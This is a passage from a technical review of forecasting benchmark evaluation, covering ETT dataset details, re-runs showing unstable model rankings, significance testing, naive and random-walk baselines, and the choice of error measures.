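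The row counts show that the ETTm datasets are sampled every 15 minutes, not every 5. Zeng and colleagues list 69,680 rows for each ETTm dataset, exactly four times the 17,420 they list for each hourly one. At 15-minute intervals, 69,680 rows cover about 726 days, which matches the July 2016 to July 2018 range given in the README of the *Electricity Transformer Dataset (ETDataset)*. At 5-minute intervals, they would cover only about 242 days.

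The error does not affect the scores, because the code counts rows, but it does affect what they mean. With the wrong interval, a forecast of 720 steps seems to cover two and a half days, when it covers seven and a half. Zeng and colleagues also used the wrong interval to describe their test of input lengths. They give the range for the ETTm datasets, 24 to 288 steps, as 2 to 24 hours, but it is 6 to 72 hours. The longest input therefore contained three daily cycles instead of one, which makes the test somewhat more informative about daily patterns than they thought, although three days is still too short to show a weekly pattern.

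### Choosing settings by test results

The clearest case in public code of test data influencing a model's settings is Anomaly Transformer, a network for the related task of detecting unusual readings. Its code uses the test data to set the threshold above which a reading counts as unusual. In real use, nobody would have those data when setting the threshold.

In forecasting, the evidence is less direct. Qiu and colleagues tuned each method with the aim of approaching or surpassing the results in its original paper. This helps prevent careless reruns from making older methods look worse than they are. But the published results are test scores, so checking whether a method has reached them means looking at its test error during tuning. Some of these published scores may also come from code that dropped the last batch.

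Qiu and colleagues tried up to eight sets of hyperparameters (settings, such as network size, that training does not learn) per method and kept the best result. In describing the search, they do not specify whether they judged "best" by validation or test error. According to Brigato and colleagues, another benchmark, BasicTS+, also tuned models to at least match their published results, and it reported the best score from four input lengths. Neither description proves that anyone chose settings by test error. If researchers published the validation error of every setting they tried, readers could check that the selected one had the lowest.

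## Large re-runs and the stability of rankings (2024 to 2026)

One way to avoid copied scores and faulty data loaders is to retrain all the models with the same code and the same tuning effort. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) did this in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, training more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets. None of the published models was reliably better than the rest, and small choices about how to summarise the results changed which one ranked first.

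### Five models, one search

The comparison covers DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer, a newer Transformer that can also use outside variables. Seven of the 14 datasets are the commonly used four ETT sets, Electricity, Weather and Exchange-Rate. The other seven are far longer, with up to 3.8 million time steps, and include brain recordings, air pollution, rainfall and pedestrian counts.

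According to the appendix, the search covered these settings:

| Setting | Most models | TimeMixer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-back window L | 96, 192, 336, 720 | the same |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | the same |
| Layers | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Width of the network | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 | 16, 32, 64, 128 |

TimeMixer has a smaller search range because its larger versions needed more than 49 GB of memory at L = 720. Each search ran 40 trials with Optuna, a program that uses earlier trials to pick the next settings. That is about a tenth of the 384 possible combinations for most models and about a fifth of TimeMixer's 192. DLinear has no layers or width to choose, so it has only 16 distinct combinations. The same number of trials therefore searches a simple model's settings much more thoroughly than a complex model's.

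Brigato and colleagues then trained each chosen model with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. They report both the mean and the best of the three runs. Running 40 trials for each of five models on each of 14 datasets requires training 2,800 networks, and the final runs at four horizons add 840. The sum fits the stated total only if they used one search per model and dataset for all four horizons, so the chosen L was probably the same for H = 96 and H = 720.

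Tuning cut DLinear's MSE on Weather at H = 96 by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. It also removed TimeMixer's published lead over iTransformer on the ETT datasets. In the original publications, the average MSE on these datasets was 0.333 for TimeMixer and 0.383 for iTransformer, which had used L = 96. In the re-run, it was 0.349 for TimeMixer and 0.344 for iTransformer.

Brigato and colleagues checked their search by repeating it for some models and datasets at H = 96. The second search produced almost the same errors, except for PatchTST on the Beijing air data and TimeXer on a dataset of benzene concentrations.

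### The winner depends on the summary

An average rank orders the models from 1 to 5 on each dataset and takes the mean of those positions, so five equally good models would all be near 3. The first four rows below come from Brigato and colleagues. The other four apply the same calculation to parts of their detailed results, using the mean MSE over seeds. (One printed average, TimeMixer's on Electricity, repeats its ETTm2 score. The ranks here use 0.156, the value in another of the paper's tables.)

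| Basis of the ranking | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, mean of three seeds | 3.21 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| MSE, best of three seeds | 3.43 | 2.71 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| MAE, mean of three seeds | 3.07 | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| MAE, best of three seeds | 3.29 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 2.64 | 2.93 |
| H = 96 only | 3.21 | 2.64 | 3.43 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
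| H = 720 only | 2.86 | 3.29 | 2.79 | 3.14 | 2.93 |
| The seven usual datasets | 3.43 | 2.29 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.00 |
| The seven other datasets | 3.00 | 3.57 | 2.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

PatchTST ranks first at a forecast horizon of H = 96 and last at H = 720, while the reverse is true of iTransformer. PatchTST also ranks first on the usual datasets, as it did in Abdelmalak and colleagues' re-run, but last on the other seven.

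Averaging the errors instead of the ranks gives yet another result. iTransformer has a mean MSE of 0.570 over the 14 datasets, 20% below TimeXer's 0.712. Nearly all of that lead comes from MotorImagery, a brain-recording dataset. Without it, the means are 0.483 for iTransformer and 0.486 for TimeXer, and using each model's best seed instead of its mean over seeds puts TimeXer ahead, 0.473 to 0.477. TimeMixer's mean MSE of 2,408 is a poor guide to its usual accuracy. On Exchange-Rate at H = 336, its MSE averaged 134,815 over three seeds, but its best run scored 1.58, so at least one run must have failed completely.

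### Testing the ranks

Brigato and colleagues built a sixth model, iPatch, from parts of iTransformer and PatchTST to show how easily a new design can appear to be the best. iPatch had the best average rank of the six, 3.07, and the second-lowest mean MSE, which many papers would have presented as a new state of the art.

They then applied the Friedman test, which asks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. For k models on N datasets, with R as a model's average rank, the statistic is

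$$Q = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2 \times \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}$$

Six equally good models would each have an average rank near 3.5. The squared differences from 3.5 add up to 0.286, and multiplying by the last fraction, which is 4, gives a statistic of 1.14. It would have to exceed about 11 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.95, meaning that six equally good models would produce ranks at least this uneven 95% of the time.

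They compared pairs of models with the sign test, which counts the datasets each model wins and checks the split against what coin tosses would produce. Only one of the 15 pairs differed significantly, with iPatch beating iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets (reported p = 0.05). The exact probability of 11 or more heads in 14 tosses is 0.029, or 0.057 if a win for either model would have counted. This pair is a natural one to single out because iPatch was designed to improve on iTransformer. But one result of this size is not surprising among 15 comparisons, so the evidence for iPatch is modest.

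### A gap of 0.002

Suppose that on ETTh1 at H = 720, model A has an MSE of 0.410 and model B 0.412, each averaged over three seeds. Single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.003, roughly what Abdelmalak and colleagues measured for PatchTST on this dataset. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical size by chance alone, is

$$0.003 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.0024$$

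The gap is smaller than that. Two equally good models would differ by 0.002 or more about 41% of the time, and each model would need about 18 seeds before the gap reached two standard errors. Few papers use that many. *FEATHer* (2026), which introduces a small frequency-based model, is an exception and reports training every model 30 times with only the seed changed.

Running more seeds does not reduce the other source of chance, the test period. As an invented example, suppose A's MSE minus B's on the four non-overlapping stretches of the ETTh1 test data is −0.030, +0.012, −0.015 and +0.025. The mean is −0.002, as before, but its standard error is 0.0125, six times the gap. With only four values, A would need a lead of about 0.040 to be significant. Real test periods can matter this much. In the TFB experiment on ETTh2, leaving out the last incomplete batch reversed the order of PatchTST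 and FEDformer.

Developers also have many chances to report a first place for their model. If ten equally good models compete on nine datasets, each has a 61% chance of coming first on at least one. The chance rises if developers can choose between MSE and MAE, between a fixed and a tuned L, or among several versions of their own model.

Papers also differ in the amount of tuning. Abdelmalak and colleagues allowed 20 trials for each case, and Brigato and colleagues allowed 40 for each search. *AnchorMTS* (November 2026), a paper on another new model, lists six configurations for 13 of its 24 combinations of dataset and horizon, and 24 configurations for the other 11. If all configurations were equally good and a team kept the lowest test score, going from six trials to 24 would lower the expected score by 0.7 standard deviations, or 0.002 with the seed variation above. Even when a team selects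 on validation data, a longer search is more likely to find settings that suit the model.

### Which tests suit overlapping windows

An ordinary paired t-test on the errors of all 2,161 windows is the wrong test for ETTh1 at H = 720 because it assumes that the windows are independent, and neighbouring ones overlap almost completely. Even if the hourly differences between two models were unrelated, the overlap alone would make the standard error about 25 times too small, so almost any gap would look significant. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses ranks of the differences instead of their sizes, has the same fault when applied to every window.

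Keeping only non-overlapping windows removes most of the problem but leaves little data. With four pairs, neither the Wilcoxon test nor the sign test can produce a two-sided p-value below 0.125, even if one model wins all four.

The Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use to compare two sets of forecasts, suits overlapping windows better. It uses the difference in error at each forecast origin and accounts for the correlation between neighbouring origins when estimating the standard error. A block bootstrap also accounts for this correlation, by resampling whole stretches of the test period, each at least H steps long. Both methods need a test period many times longer than H. The ETTh1 test period contains 30 non-overlapping stretches at H = 96, which is workable, but only four at H = 720, too few for either method to estimate the correlation well.

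A t-test across seeds is a valid test of whether model A would still beat model B on the same test period if both were retrained. Even a very small p-value cannot support a claim about other periods.

The Friedman and sign tests avoid the overlap because they use one result per dataset, however many windows it is based on. But they assume that the datasets are independent. The four ETT sets record only two electrical transformers, so the 14 datasets in the re-run come from at most 12 separate sources.

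### Counting wins

Many papers summarise their results by counting the cases in which their model has the lowest error. *Time-LLM* (2023), which adapts a language model to forecasting, reports the best result in 36 of 40 cases. Its table lists 36 first places for Time-LLM, 17 for PatchTST and 1 for DLinear. These add up to 54, so the 40 cases cannot each have a single winner. *LETS Forecast* (2025) counts 45 wins for its model, DeepEDM, and 34 for the runner-up, after choosing the best of four input lengths for every model. *STeP-TS* (October 2026) still summarises its results by counting first and second places.

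Counting the cells each model wins overstates the evidence because the cells are related. The four horizons use nearly the same test period, and MSE and MAE measure the same forecasts. Comparing two models on eight datasets, with four horizons and two measures, gives 64 cells. If one model wins 48 of them and the cells are independent, the p-value is below 0.0001. But if all eight cells for a dataset always favor the same model, 48 wins amount to six datasets out of eight, and the p-value is 0.29. Real tables lie somewhere between these extremes. Win counts also treat a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1.

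Brigato and colleagues criticize TFB and BasicTS+ for relying on win counts without a significance test. They are equally critical of averaging errors across datasets, as the Time Series Library's developers do, because one extreme dataset can decide the result.

### Choosing the datasets

The re-run's own first places show how much the choice of datasets matters. By mean MSE over the four horizons, they divide almost evenly:

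| Model | Datasets on which it came first |
|---|---|
| DLinear | ETTm2, AustraliaRainfall, KDDCup2018 |
| PatchTST | ETTh1, ETTm1, PedestrianCounts |
| iTransformer | BeijingAir, MotorImagery |
| TimeMixer | ETTh2, Electricity, BenzeneConcentration |
| TimeXer | Weather, Exchange-Rate, TDBrain |

A paper that tested on the right three datasets could show a clean sweep for any of four models, and for iTransformer with two.

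Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's rank. They ranked 13 methods, from exponential smoothing to Informer, on what they describe as 13 datasets, although their table lists 14. For each method, they looked for the subsets on which it ranked highest. With a choice of three datasets, 54% of the methods could come first and 92% could reach the top three. With four datasets, which they say is what most studies report, the figures were 46% and 77%. Adding more datasets helps only gradually, and with six, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. Informer could rank first with as many as five datasets, even though its rank on single datasets ranged from 1 to 13.

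The 46% is the share of methods that look best on at least one of the 715 possible sets of four datasets chosen from 13. It is not the probability that a given method looks best on a random set, and it does not mean that researchers deliberately search for favorable sets. Roque and colleagues use the word "cherry-picking" for accidental selection as well.

Their data also differ from the standard long-horizon collection. Most of their datasets contain monthly, quarterly or yearly readings from the M competitions and similar sources, with horizons of 6 to 18 steps. Only ETTh1 and ETTh2 are from the standard collection, each as a single series with H = 48. Their Traffic dataset has 207 daily series rather than the usual 862 hourly ones. They score forecasts by a percentage error instead of MSE. The 46% figure therefore cannot be assumed to hold for long-horizon papers, though the even spread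 of first places in the re-run suggests that the same danger exists there.

### The journal version

*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026) extended the study to eight models by adding baselines from the most active design families, and still covers 14 datasets. The searches alone took about 5,000 networks, while the earlier figure of 3,500 counted all the networks in the study. The journal article dropped the label "position" and added "supervised" to the title. The added word limits the conclusion to models trained on the dataset they forecast and excludes pretrained ones.

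The main finding in both versions is that slight changes in setup or error measure can overturn the impression that new models are advancing the state of the art. Both recommend that researchers put less effort into ever more complex designs and more into standard evaluation, with reproducible tuning and significance tests. The 2025 paper also recommends tuning every baseline with equal care, including its L, because giving all models L = 96 knowingly handicaps DLinear. It warns against charts whose scales magnify tiny differences and recommends looking for datasets on which models really do differ.

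### Re-runs that disagree

*Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced BasicTS+, which runs more than 45 models on 20 datasets through one training program. Shao and colleagues agree that published results are unreliable. For Graph WaveNet, a traffic-forecasting network, an earlier paper reported a mean absolute error of 28.15 on a road dataset. Shao and colleagues got 18.80, a third lower, with the same 12 input and 12 output steps. They blame differences in data processing, training settings and the code that computes the errors.

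They explain the contradictions differently. They argue that how models compare depends systematically on the data, with simple linear networks beating advanced ones only on datasets without stable patterns, such as those whose level drifts. If so, the best model would change from dataset to dataset in ways a researcher could predict.

Brigato and colleagues reply that this comparison left out PatchTST, the strongest recent Transformer at the time. In their own runs at H = 96, PatchTST beat DLinear on PedestrianCounts, which has a clear daily cycle, and on Exchange-Rate, which has none. The Exchange-Rate result gives their reply little support, because the MSEs were 0.095 for PatchTST and 0.096 for DLinear, and they warn readers to ignore gaps this small. At H = 720 on Exchange-Rate, DLinear scored 0.568 and PatchTST 1.515, but the test data contain only two separate stretches at that horizon,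 so this result does not confirm Shao and colleagues' rule either.

Rankings in BasicTS+ also depend on the error measure. On ETTh1, Crossformer has a lower standardised MAE than FEDformer (0.456 against 0.460) but a higher MAE in original units (1.83 against 1.71). Some rankings are the same under all five measures in the table. For example, PatchTST beats Autoformer, FEDformer and Crossformer on every measure for both ETTh1 and ETTh2.

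Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, think that better tuning and more datasets would not be enough. Models differ in several ways at once, and papers credit the one that is new. One overlooked difference is whether all channels share the same parameters (a "global" model) or each channel also has a few of its own (a "hybrid"). TimeMixer's code includes such extra parameters and iTransformer's does not. Moretti and colleagues ran both models both ways, with L = 96, H = 96 and three seeds:

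| Dataset | Model | MSE, hybrid | MSE, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.180 |
| Electricity | iTransformer | 0.139 | 0.154 |
| Weather | TimeMixer | 0.164 | 0.178 |
| Weather | iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.170 |

TimeMixer beats iTransformer on both datasets when both models are in their original forms, but iTransformer wins when both are hybrid or both are global. The standard deviations over seeds are 0.002 or less, so training noise cannot explain the reversal. The extra parameters do not always help. On Traffic, they raised iTransformer's error from 0.409 to 0.435.

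In slides for the 2026 ICML conference, Moretti and colleagues say that properly configured simple networks match or beat complex ones. They found that removing the part of a model that links channels often maintained or improved its accuracy. They propose a standard form on which developers would declare such choices. They still call the field's progress tangible in many applications.

Some papers still find a fairly consistent winner after tuning every model. *MSAR* (November 2026) tuned its new model and five baselines within one search space, with L chosen from 96, 192, 320 and 512. MSAR had the lowest average MSE and MAE on ETTm1, ETTm2 and ETTh1. On ETTh2 it had the lowest MAE, but the rival model DUET had a lower MSE. This comparison is fairer than most, but the four datasets come from only two electrical transformers, and a sign test on four results could not be significant even if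 MSAR had won all four.

*Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that a carefully tuned linear regression outperforms iTransformer and many other deep networks. By contrast, Brigato and colleagues' tuned linear model, DLinear, beat iTransformer on only 6 of 14 datasets. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different linear models and different benchmarks.

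### No champion, but not no difference

The re-runs support the claim that no model wins everywhere well, but they do not establish the much stronger claim that the models are equally good, because a test can fail to detect a real difference. Suppose one model beats another on 70% of all datasets. In a sample of 14, it would have only a 36% chance of winning the 11 or more that Brigato and colleagues counted as significant. The Friedman test is also weak with so few datasets. In the usual follow-up test for six models, two average ranks must differ by about 2.0 to count as different, and the largest difference in the study was 0.64.

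Brigato and colleagues argue that if their search missed the best settings, this would only support their point that rankings are fragile. This argument is incomplete because poor settings add noise that can hide a real difference between designs.

Some differences in their scores are too large to ignore. On MotorImagery at H = 96, iTransformer's MSE was 0.47 and the next best was 1.27. On TDBrain, the other set of brain recordings, DLinear's average error was 17% higher than that of the next-worst model. But on seven of the 14 datasets, the runner-up was within 1% of the winner, so a user could reasonably choose whichever of the two needs less compute. The study also began with models that had already done well, so its results are no reason to think that Informer, which lost to simple linear models by a wide margin, is as good as PatchTST.

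To show that two models are equivalent, researchers would have to state in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 2% of the MSE. They would then need enough independent data to show that the true difference lies within that margin, and four stretches of ETTh1 would not be enough.

Artificial data can also show when models differ, because researchers can generate as much as they need and change one property at a time. *Benchmarking M-LTSF* (2025) generates a separate dataset for each combination of signal type, frequency band, noise type and noise level, and each dataset has 800 channels and 35,040 steps. The results can therefore show a specific weakness that an average could hide, such as poor forecasts of fast cycles in heavy noise. All the tests use L = 96 and H = 96, however, so they cannot show whether the same strengths and weaknesses persist at 720 steps.

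## What the datasets and the averaged errors leave out (2022 to 2026)

Retraining every model with equal care shows which has the lowest error on the usual datasets, but not whether those datasets resemble the series people need to forecast, or whether the forecast with the lowest MSE is the most useful. Several critics have addressed these questions since 2022.

### Datasets that repeat themselves

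Most of the nine standard datasets have a strong, regular cycle. Electricity and Traffic follow the day and the working week, Weather and the four ETT sets mainly follow the day, and ILI follows the yearly flu season. Only Exchange-Rate has no regular cycle. Saqur and colleagues argue that this makes the collection too narrow. It tests whether a model can continue a stable cycle, which simple models do well, and hardly tests how well it forecasts through sudden breaks or changing volatility.

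Their main evidence is autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a shifted copy of itself. A daily cycle produces a peak at a shift of 24 steps in hourly data and 144 steps in ten-minute data. On Weather, 11 of the 16 channels they list peak between 133 and 145 steps in both the training and the test data. The other five measure wind and rain and have no stable cycle. Wind speed, for example, peaks at 4 steps in the training data and 102 in the test data.

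Saqur and colleagues' plots for ETTh1 only partly support their claim that the ETT peaks are strikingly similar in training and test data. Just three of the seven channels have the marked peak at the same shift in both parts of the data, at 22 or 24 hours. Each of the other four has a marked peak between 9 and 16 hours in at least one part.

Saqur and colleagues want researchers to replace or substantially expand the standard collection with series that contain structural breaks, changing volatility and drifting relationships. They do not list individual datasets to drop. However, irregular series may be impossible to forecast far ahead. Zeng and colleagues suspect that long-term forecasting works only for series with a fairly clear trend and cycle. If they are right, a more irregular benchmark would be more realistic for some fields but worse at separating good models from bad ones, since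 no model could do much better than a naive forecast.

### An old method on the ETT data

Saqur and colleagues also collected published scores for the ETT datasets and set them beside those of AR, the plain autoregression that had nearly matched LSTNet in 2017. The table compares AR's MSE with those of three neural models, including TimeMixer++, a network from 2025. DLinear has a range because Saqur and colleagues list up to three scores for it, from different papers and their own runs:

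| Dataset | H | AR | TimeMixer++ | iTransformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.358 | 0.361 | 0.386 | 0.375–0.397 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.424 | 0.467 | 0.503 | 0.472–0.523 |
| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.271 | 0.276 | 0.297 | 0.289–0.340 |
| ETTh2 | 720 | 0.395 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.605–0.839 |
| ETTm1 | 96 | 0.299 | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.299–0.346 |
| ETTm1 | 720 | 0.426 | 0.440 | 0.491 | 0.425–0.473 |
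| ETTm2 | 96 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.167–0.193 |
| ETTm2 | 720 | 0.366 | 0.373 | 0.412 | 0.397–0.558 |

Across the four horizons, AR's MSE is lower than iTransformer's in all 16 comparisons and lower than TimeMixer++'s in 14. AR models usually forecast one step at a time, so the result also suggests that feeding forecasts back as inputs need not hurt accuracy badly when the one-step model is good.

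Most scores in the comparison are copied from other papers, and the table lists no look-back windows, so AR may have received more history than the other models. The spread in DLinear's scores shows how much such conditions matter. SparseTSF, a network with fewer than 1,000 parameters, has a published MSE of 0.307 on ETTh2 at H = 720, but Saqur and colleagues got 0.383 when they ran it. Even so, the comparison is strong enough to show that a paper on the ETT data should include a classical method.

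They ask for three kinds of baseline in every paper: naive forecasts, well-tuned classical methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and simple learned models such as DLinear. The baselines should fit the data, with a seasonal baseline for a seasonal series and a model that can switch between regimes for a series with sudden breaks. Their own table has no naive forecast, so it cannot show how much of AR's accuracy comes from repeating the previous day.

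They also want specialist baselines, such as GraphCast, a neural network for global weather forecasting. They overstate their case when they object that general forecasting papers claim to predict weather 30 days ahead on the standard Weather dataset, while GraphCast is reliable for only 10 to 12 days. The dataset has a reading every ten minutes, so 720 steps cover only five days. They also describe the dataset as American, although the channels they analyse belong to the German file that replaced Informer's.

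NeurIPS rejected the paper from its 2025 track for position papers. Two of the three reviewers favoured acceptance, but the area chair objected that several of the concerns were already familiar and that the paper did not engage with newer benchmarks.

### Exchange rates and the random walk

On Exchange-Rate, a naive forecast that repeats the last value did better than every Transformer that Zeng and colleagues tested. They put its advantage at around 45%. That is correct at H = 96, where its MSE was 0.081, compared with 0.148 for FEDformer, the best Transformer, but the advantage shrinks to 38%, 34% and 31% at the longer horizons.

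A random walk would produce this result. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable change ε that averages zero:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The value h steps ahead is today's value plus h such changes. Because their average is zero, the best forecast at every step is today's value. If each change has variance σ², the squared error at step h averages hσ², and the mean over a whole horizon is

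$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} h\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 (H+1)}{2}$$

The error should therefore grow almost in proportion to H. The last column below shows the MSE that this formula gives after fitting σ² to the last-value score at H = 96:

| H | Last value | FEDformer | DLinear | NLinear | Random-walk formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| 192 | 0.167 | 0.271 | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.161 |
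| 336 | 0.305 | 0.460 | 0.305 | 0.331 | 0.281 |
| 720 | 0.823 | 1.195 | 0.643 | 1.033 | 0.602 |

The formula fits well up to H = 336. At H = 720 the actual error is 37% higher than the formula gives. A long trend in the test period could explain the gap, but so could chance, because the test data contain only two separate stretches of that length.

On a true random walk, a model that departs from the last value adds the average square of its departure to the MSE, because the departure can't be related to future changes. FEDformer's excess of 0.067 at H = 96 would correspond to a typical departure of 0.26 training standard deviations. Zeng and colleagues attribute the excess to wrong trends, which the Transformers may have learned from sudden changes in the training data. NLinear shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It would repeat the last value if all its weights and its constant were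 zero, so what it learned from the training data made it worse at every horizon.

On Exchange-Rate, DLinear beats repeating the last value by 22% at H = 720. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022), a tutorial on common mistakes, explains that any advantage over the last value on a pure random walk is due to chance, and that a large enough dataset should show it to be spurious. Real exchange rates may contain some predictable movement, so DLinear's lead could be genuine, but Exchange-Rate is too small at this horizon to tell.

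Hewamalage and colleagues warn that share prices, wind speed and wind power often behave similarly. For such series, they argue, nobody can judge a complex model without comparing it with the last-value forecast. Plots of forecasts against actual values do not help much, because a one-step forecast that copies the last value looks like the true series shifted by one step, and this is easy to mistake for skill. They also found papers that make the opposite mistake by comparing a new model with non-seasonal methods on strongly seasonal data.

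### Dividing by a naive forecast

Zeng and colleagues scored the last-value forecast on all nine datasets, so it is possible to divide each model's MSE by that of the naive baseline on the same windows. A ratio below 1 means that the model did better. These are the ratios at the shortest horizon, 24 weeks for ILI and 96 steps for the rest:

| Dataset | FEDformer's MSE | Last value's MSE | FEDformer's ratio | DLinear's ratio |
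|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.193 | 1.588 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Traffic | 0.587 | 2.723 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ETTh1 | 0.376 | 1.295 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ETTm1 | 0.379 | 1.214 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| ILI | 3.228 | 6.587 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| ETTm2 | 0.203 | 0.266 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| ETTh2 | 0.346 | 0.432 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Weather | 0.217 | 0.259 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.148 | 0.081 | 1.83 | 1.00 |

FEDformer has a much lower MSE on ETTm2 than on ETTh1, but it removed only 24% of the naive forecast's error on ETTm2, compared with 71% on ETTh1. The low ratios of model error to naive error on Electricity and Traffic exaggerate the improvement, because the last value is a poor forecast for data with a daily cycle and a seasonal baseline would be harder to beat.

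Autoformer's 38% average improvement also looks less impressive when compared with the last-value forecast. At H = 336, Autoformer's MSE on ETTm2 was 74% below that of the best competitor in its paper, but only 18% below the last-value forecast's 0.412. On Weather, its MSE was 21% below the best competitor's and 5% below the last-value forecast's. On Exchange-Rate, Autoformer reported a reduction of about 61% against the best competitor, but its error was 67% higher than the last-value forecast's. The reported reductions were large because the earlier Transformers had done very badly on these datasets. Informer did worse than the last-value forecast at every horizon on both ETTh2 and ETTm2.

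Saqur and colleagues recommend the MASE, the scaled error from the forecasting competitions, for much the same reason. But the MASE divides by the error of a one-step or one-season naive forecast, which makes it awkward for long horizons. On a random walk, the typical absolute error at step h is √h times the one-step error. The average of √h from 1 to 720 is about 18, so even the best possible forecast would have a MASE of around 18 if the volatility stayed the same. Dividing instead by the naive forecast's error at the same horizon on the test windows gives a more readable number, where 1 means the model is only as accurate as the naive forecast.

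### The mean or the median

MSE and MAE reward different forecasts. Suppose a future value Y is uncertain, with mean μ, and a model forecasts the number a. The expected squared error is

$$E\left[(Y-a)^2\right] = \text{Var}(Y) + (\mu - a)^2$$

which is lowest when a equals the mean. For the absolute error, raising a slightly increases the error whenever Y turns out lower and reduces it whenever Y turns out higher. The expected error is lowest when these cases are equally likely, at the median. In forecasting, both are conditional on the past: the mean or median of the values that could follow the given input.

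Suppose a channel's standardised reading is 0 on eight of ten similar days and 5 on the other two because of an unforeseeable cold spell. Every day, Model A forecasts the median, 0, and Model B forecasts the mean, 1.

| Model | Forecast | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (8 × 0 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 1.0 | (8 × 0 + 2 × 25) / 10 = 5.0 |
| B | 1 | (8 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 1.6 | (8 × 1 + 2 × 16) / 10 = 4.0 |

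If two models both capture a series' distribution perfectly, but one forecasts the median and the other the mean, the first will win on MAE and the second on MSE. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) therefore argues that whoever asks for a forecast must either name the error measure in advance or say which quantity they want, such as the mean or a quantile. Squared error is one of a family of measures, called Bregman functions, that reward forecasting the mean, so a user who wants the mean still has several measures to choose from.

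In published tables, MSE and MAE sometimes rank the same two models differently. On Weather, Zeng and colleagues' plain Linear model has a lower MSE but a higher MAE than NLinear at all four horizons. At H = 96, Linear has an MSE of 0.176 and an MAE of 0.236, against 0.182 and 0.232 for NLinear. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto reproduce scores for three unnamed methods from 2025, and on ETTm1 method A has a lower MSE but a higher MAE than method B at every horizon.

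The training loss can cause a split like this. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank models by MAE after training the new model on absolute error and all its competitors on squared error. The new model then learns to predict the median and the others the mean, which gives the new model an advantage unrelated to its design. Training every model on the same loss removes this advantage.

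### Errors that disappear in the average

An error averaged over all forecast steps does not show how the error grows from one step to the next. Krupakar and Kandappan (2025), in *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis*, plotted the MSE at each step on ETTm2. It rose steadily as the steps got further ahead for every model except xLSTM, a recurrent network, and Triformer, a Transformer.

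Published scores understate this growth, because the score at H = 720 includes the easy early steps. NLinear's MSE on ETTm2 is 0.274 at H = 336 and 0.368 at H = 720. If its two versions are equally accurate over the first 336 steps, and the slightly different sets of test windows don't matter, the average error over the remaining 384 steps is

$$\frac{720 \times 0.368 - 336 \times 0.274}{384} \approx 0.45$$

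That is 2.7 times its MSE of 0.167 at H = 96. A separate score for each stretch of the horizon would show this directly and require no extra training.

An average over channels hides which ones a model forecasts well. Channels with large values dominate the score when errors are in original units, which is the concern Saqur and colleagues raise about Electricity and Traffic. The standard tables largely prevent this by using standardised errors, but a channel can still dominate if it varies much more in the test period than it did in training. The average also gives every channel equal weight, even if some matter more to the user.

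Averaging over datasets can favour a model that is not the best on any of them. Suppose A has MSEs of 0.2 and 0.6 on two datasets, B has 0.6 and 0.2, and C has 0.35 on both. C has the lowest average, but A is the better choice for data like the first dataset and B for data like the second. Saqur and colleagues compare such a model to an all-round athlete who beats a champion sprinter and a chess master on their combined scores.

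Rare events are another problem for averaged errors. On ETTm2 at H = 96, a forecast that misses one reading in one channel by 10 standard deviations adds about 0.001 to the overall MSE, because the squared error of 100 is averaged over 80,640 readings. The leading models are often only a few thousandths apart. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto suggest examining the errors of individual windows, and they plot the worst, the best and a typical window for several models on ETTm2. They argue that a model may sensibly smooth over isolated outliers and that MSE penalises it for this.

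They confuse the size of a score with a ranking. If nobody could have foreseen an outlier, every reasonable model misses it. A model that tries to predict outliers will usually predict them at the wrong time, so the smooth forecast has the lower expected MSE. An outlier can still change a ranking by luck in a short test period, which is a good reason to look at individual windows.

Selecting windows by what happened in them can bias the evaluation. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a retailer who checks the forecasts for the best- and worst-selling products. Even good forecasts will look too low for the bestsellers and too high for the worst sellers, because the retailer chose the products by their actual sales. Scoring forecasts only on windows that contained a sudden jump would similarly favour a model that always predicts jumps.

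### Scoring a range of outcomes

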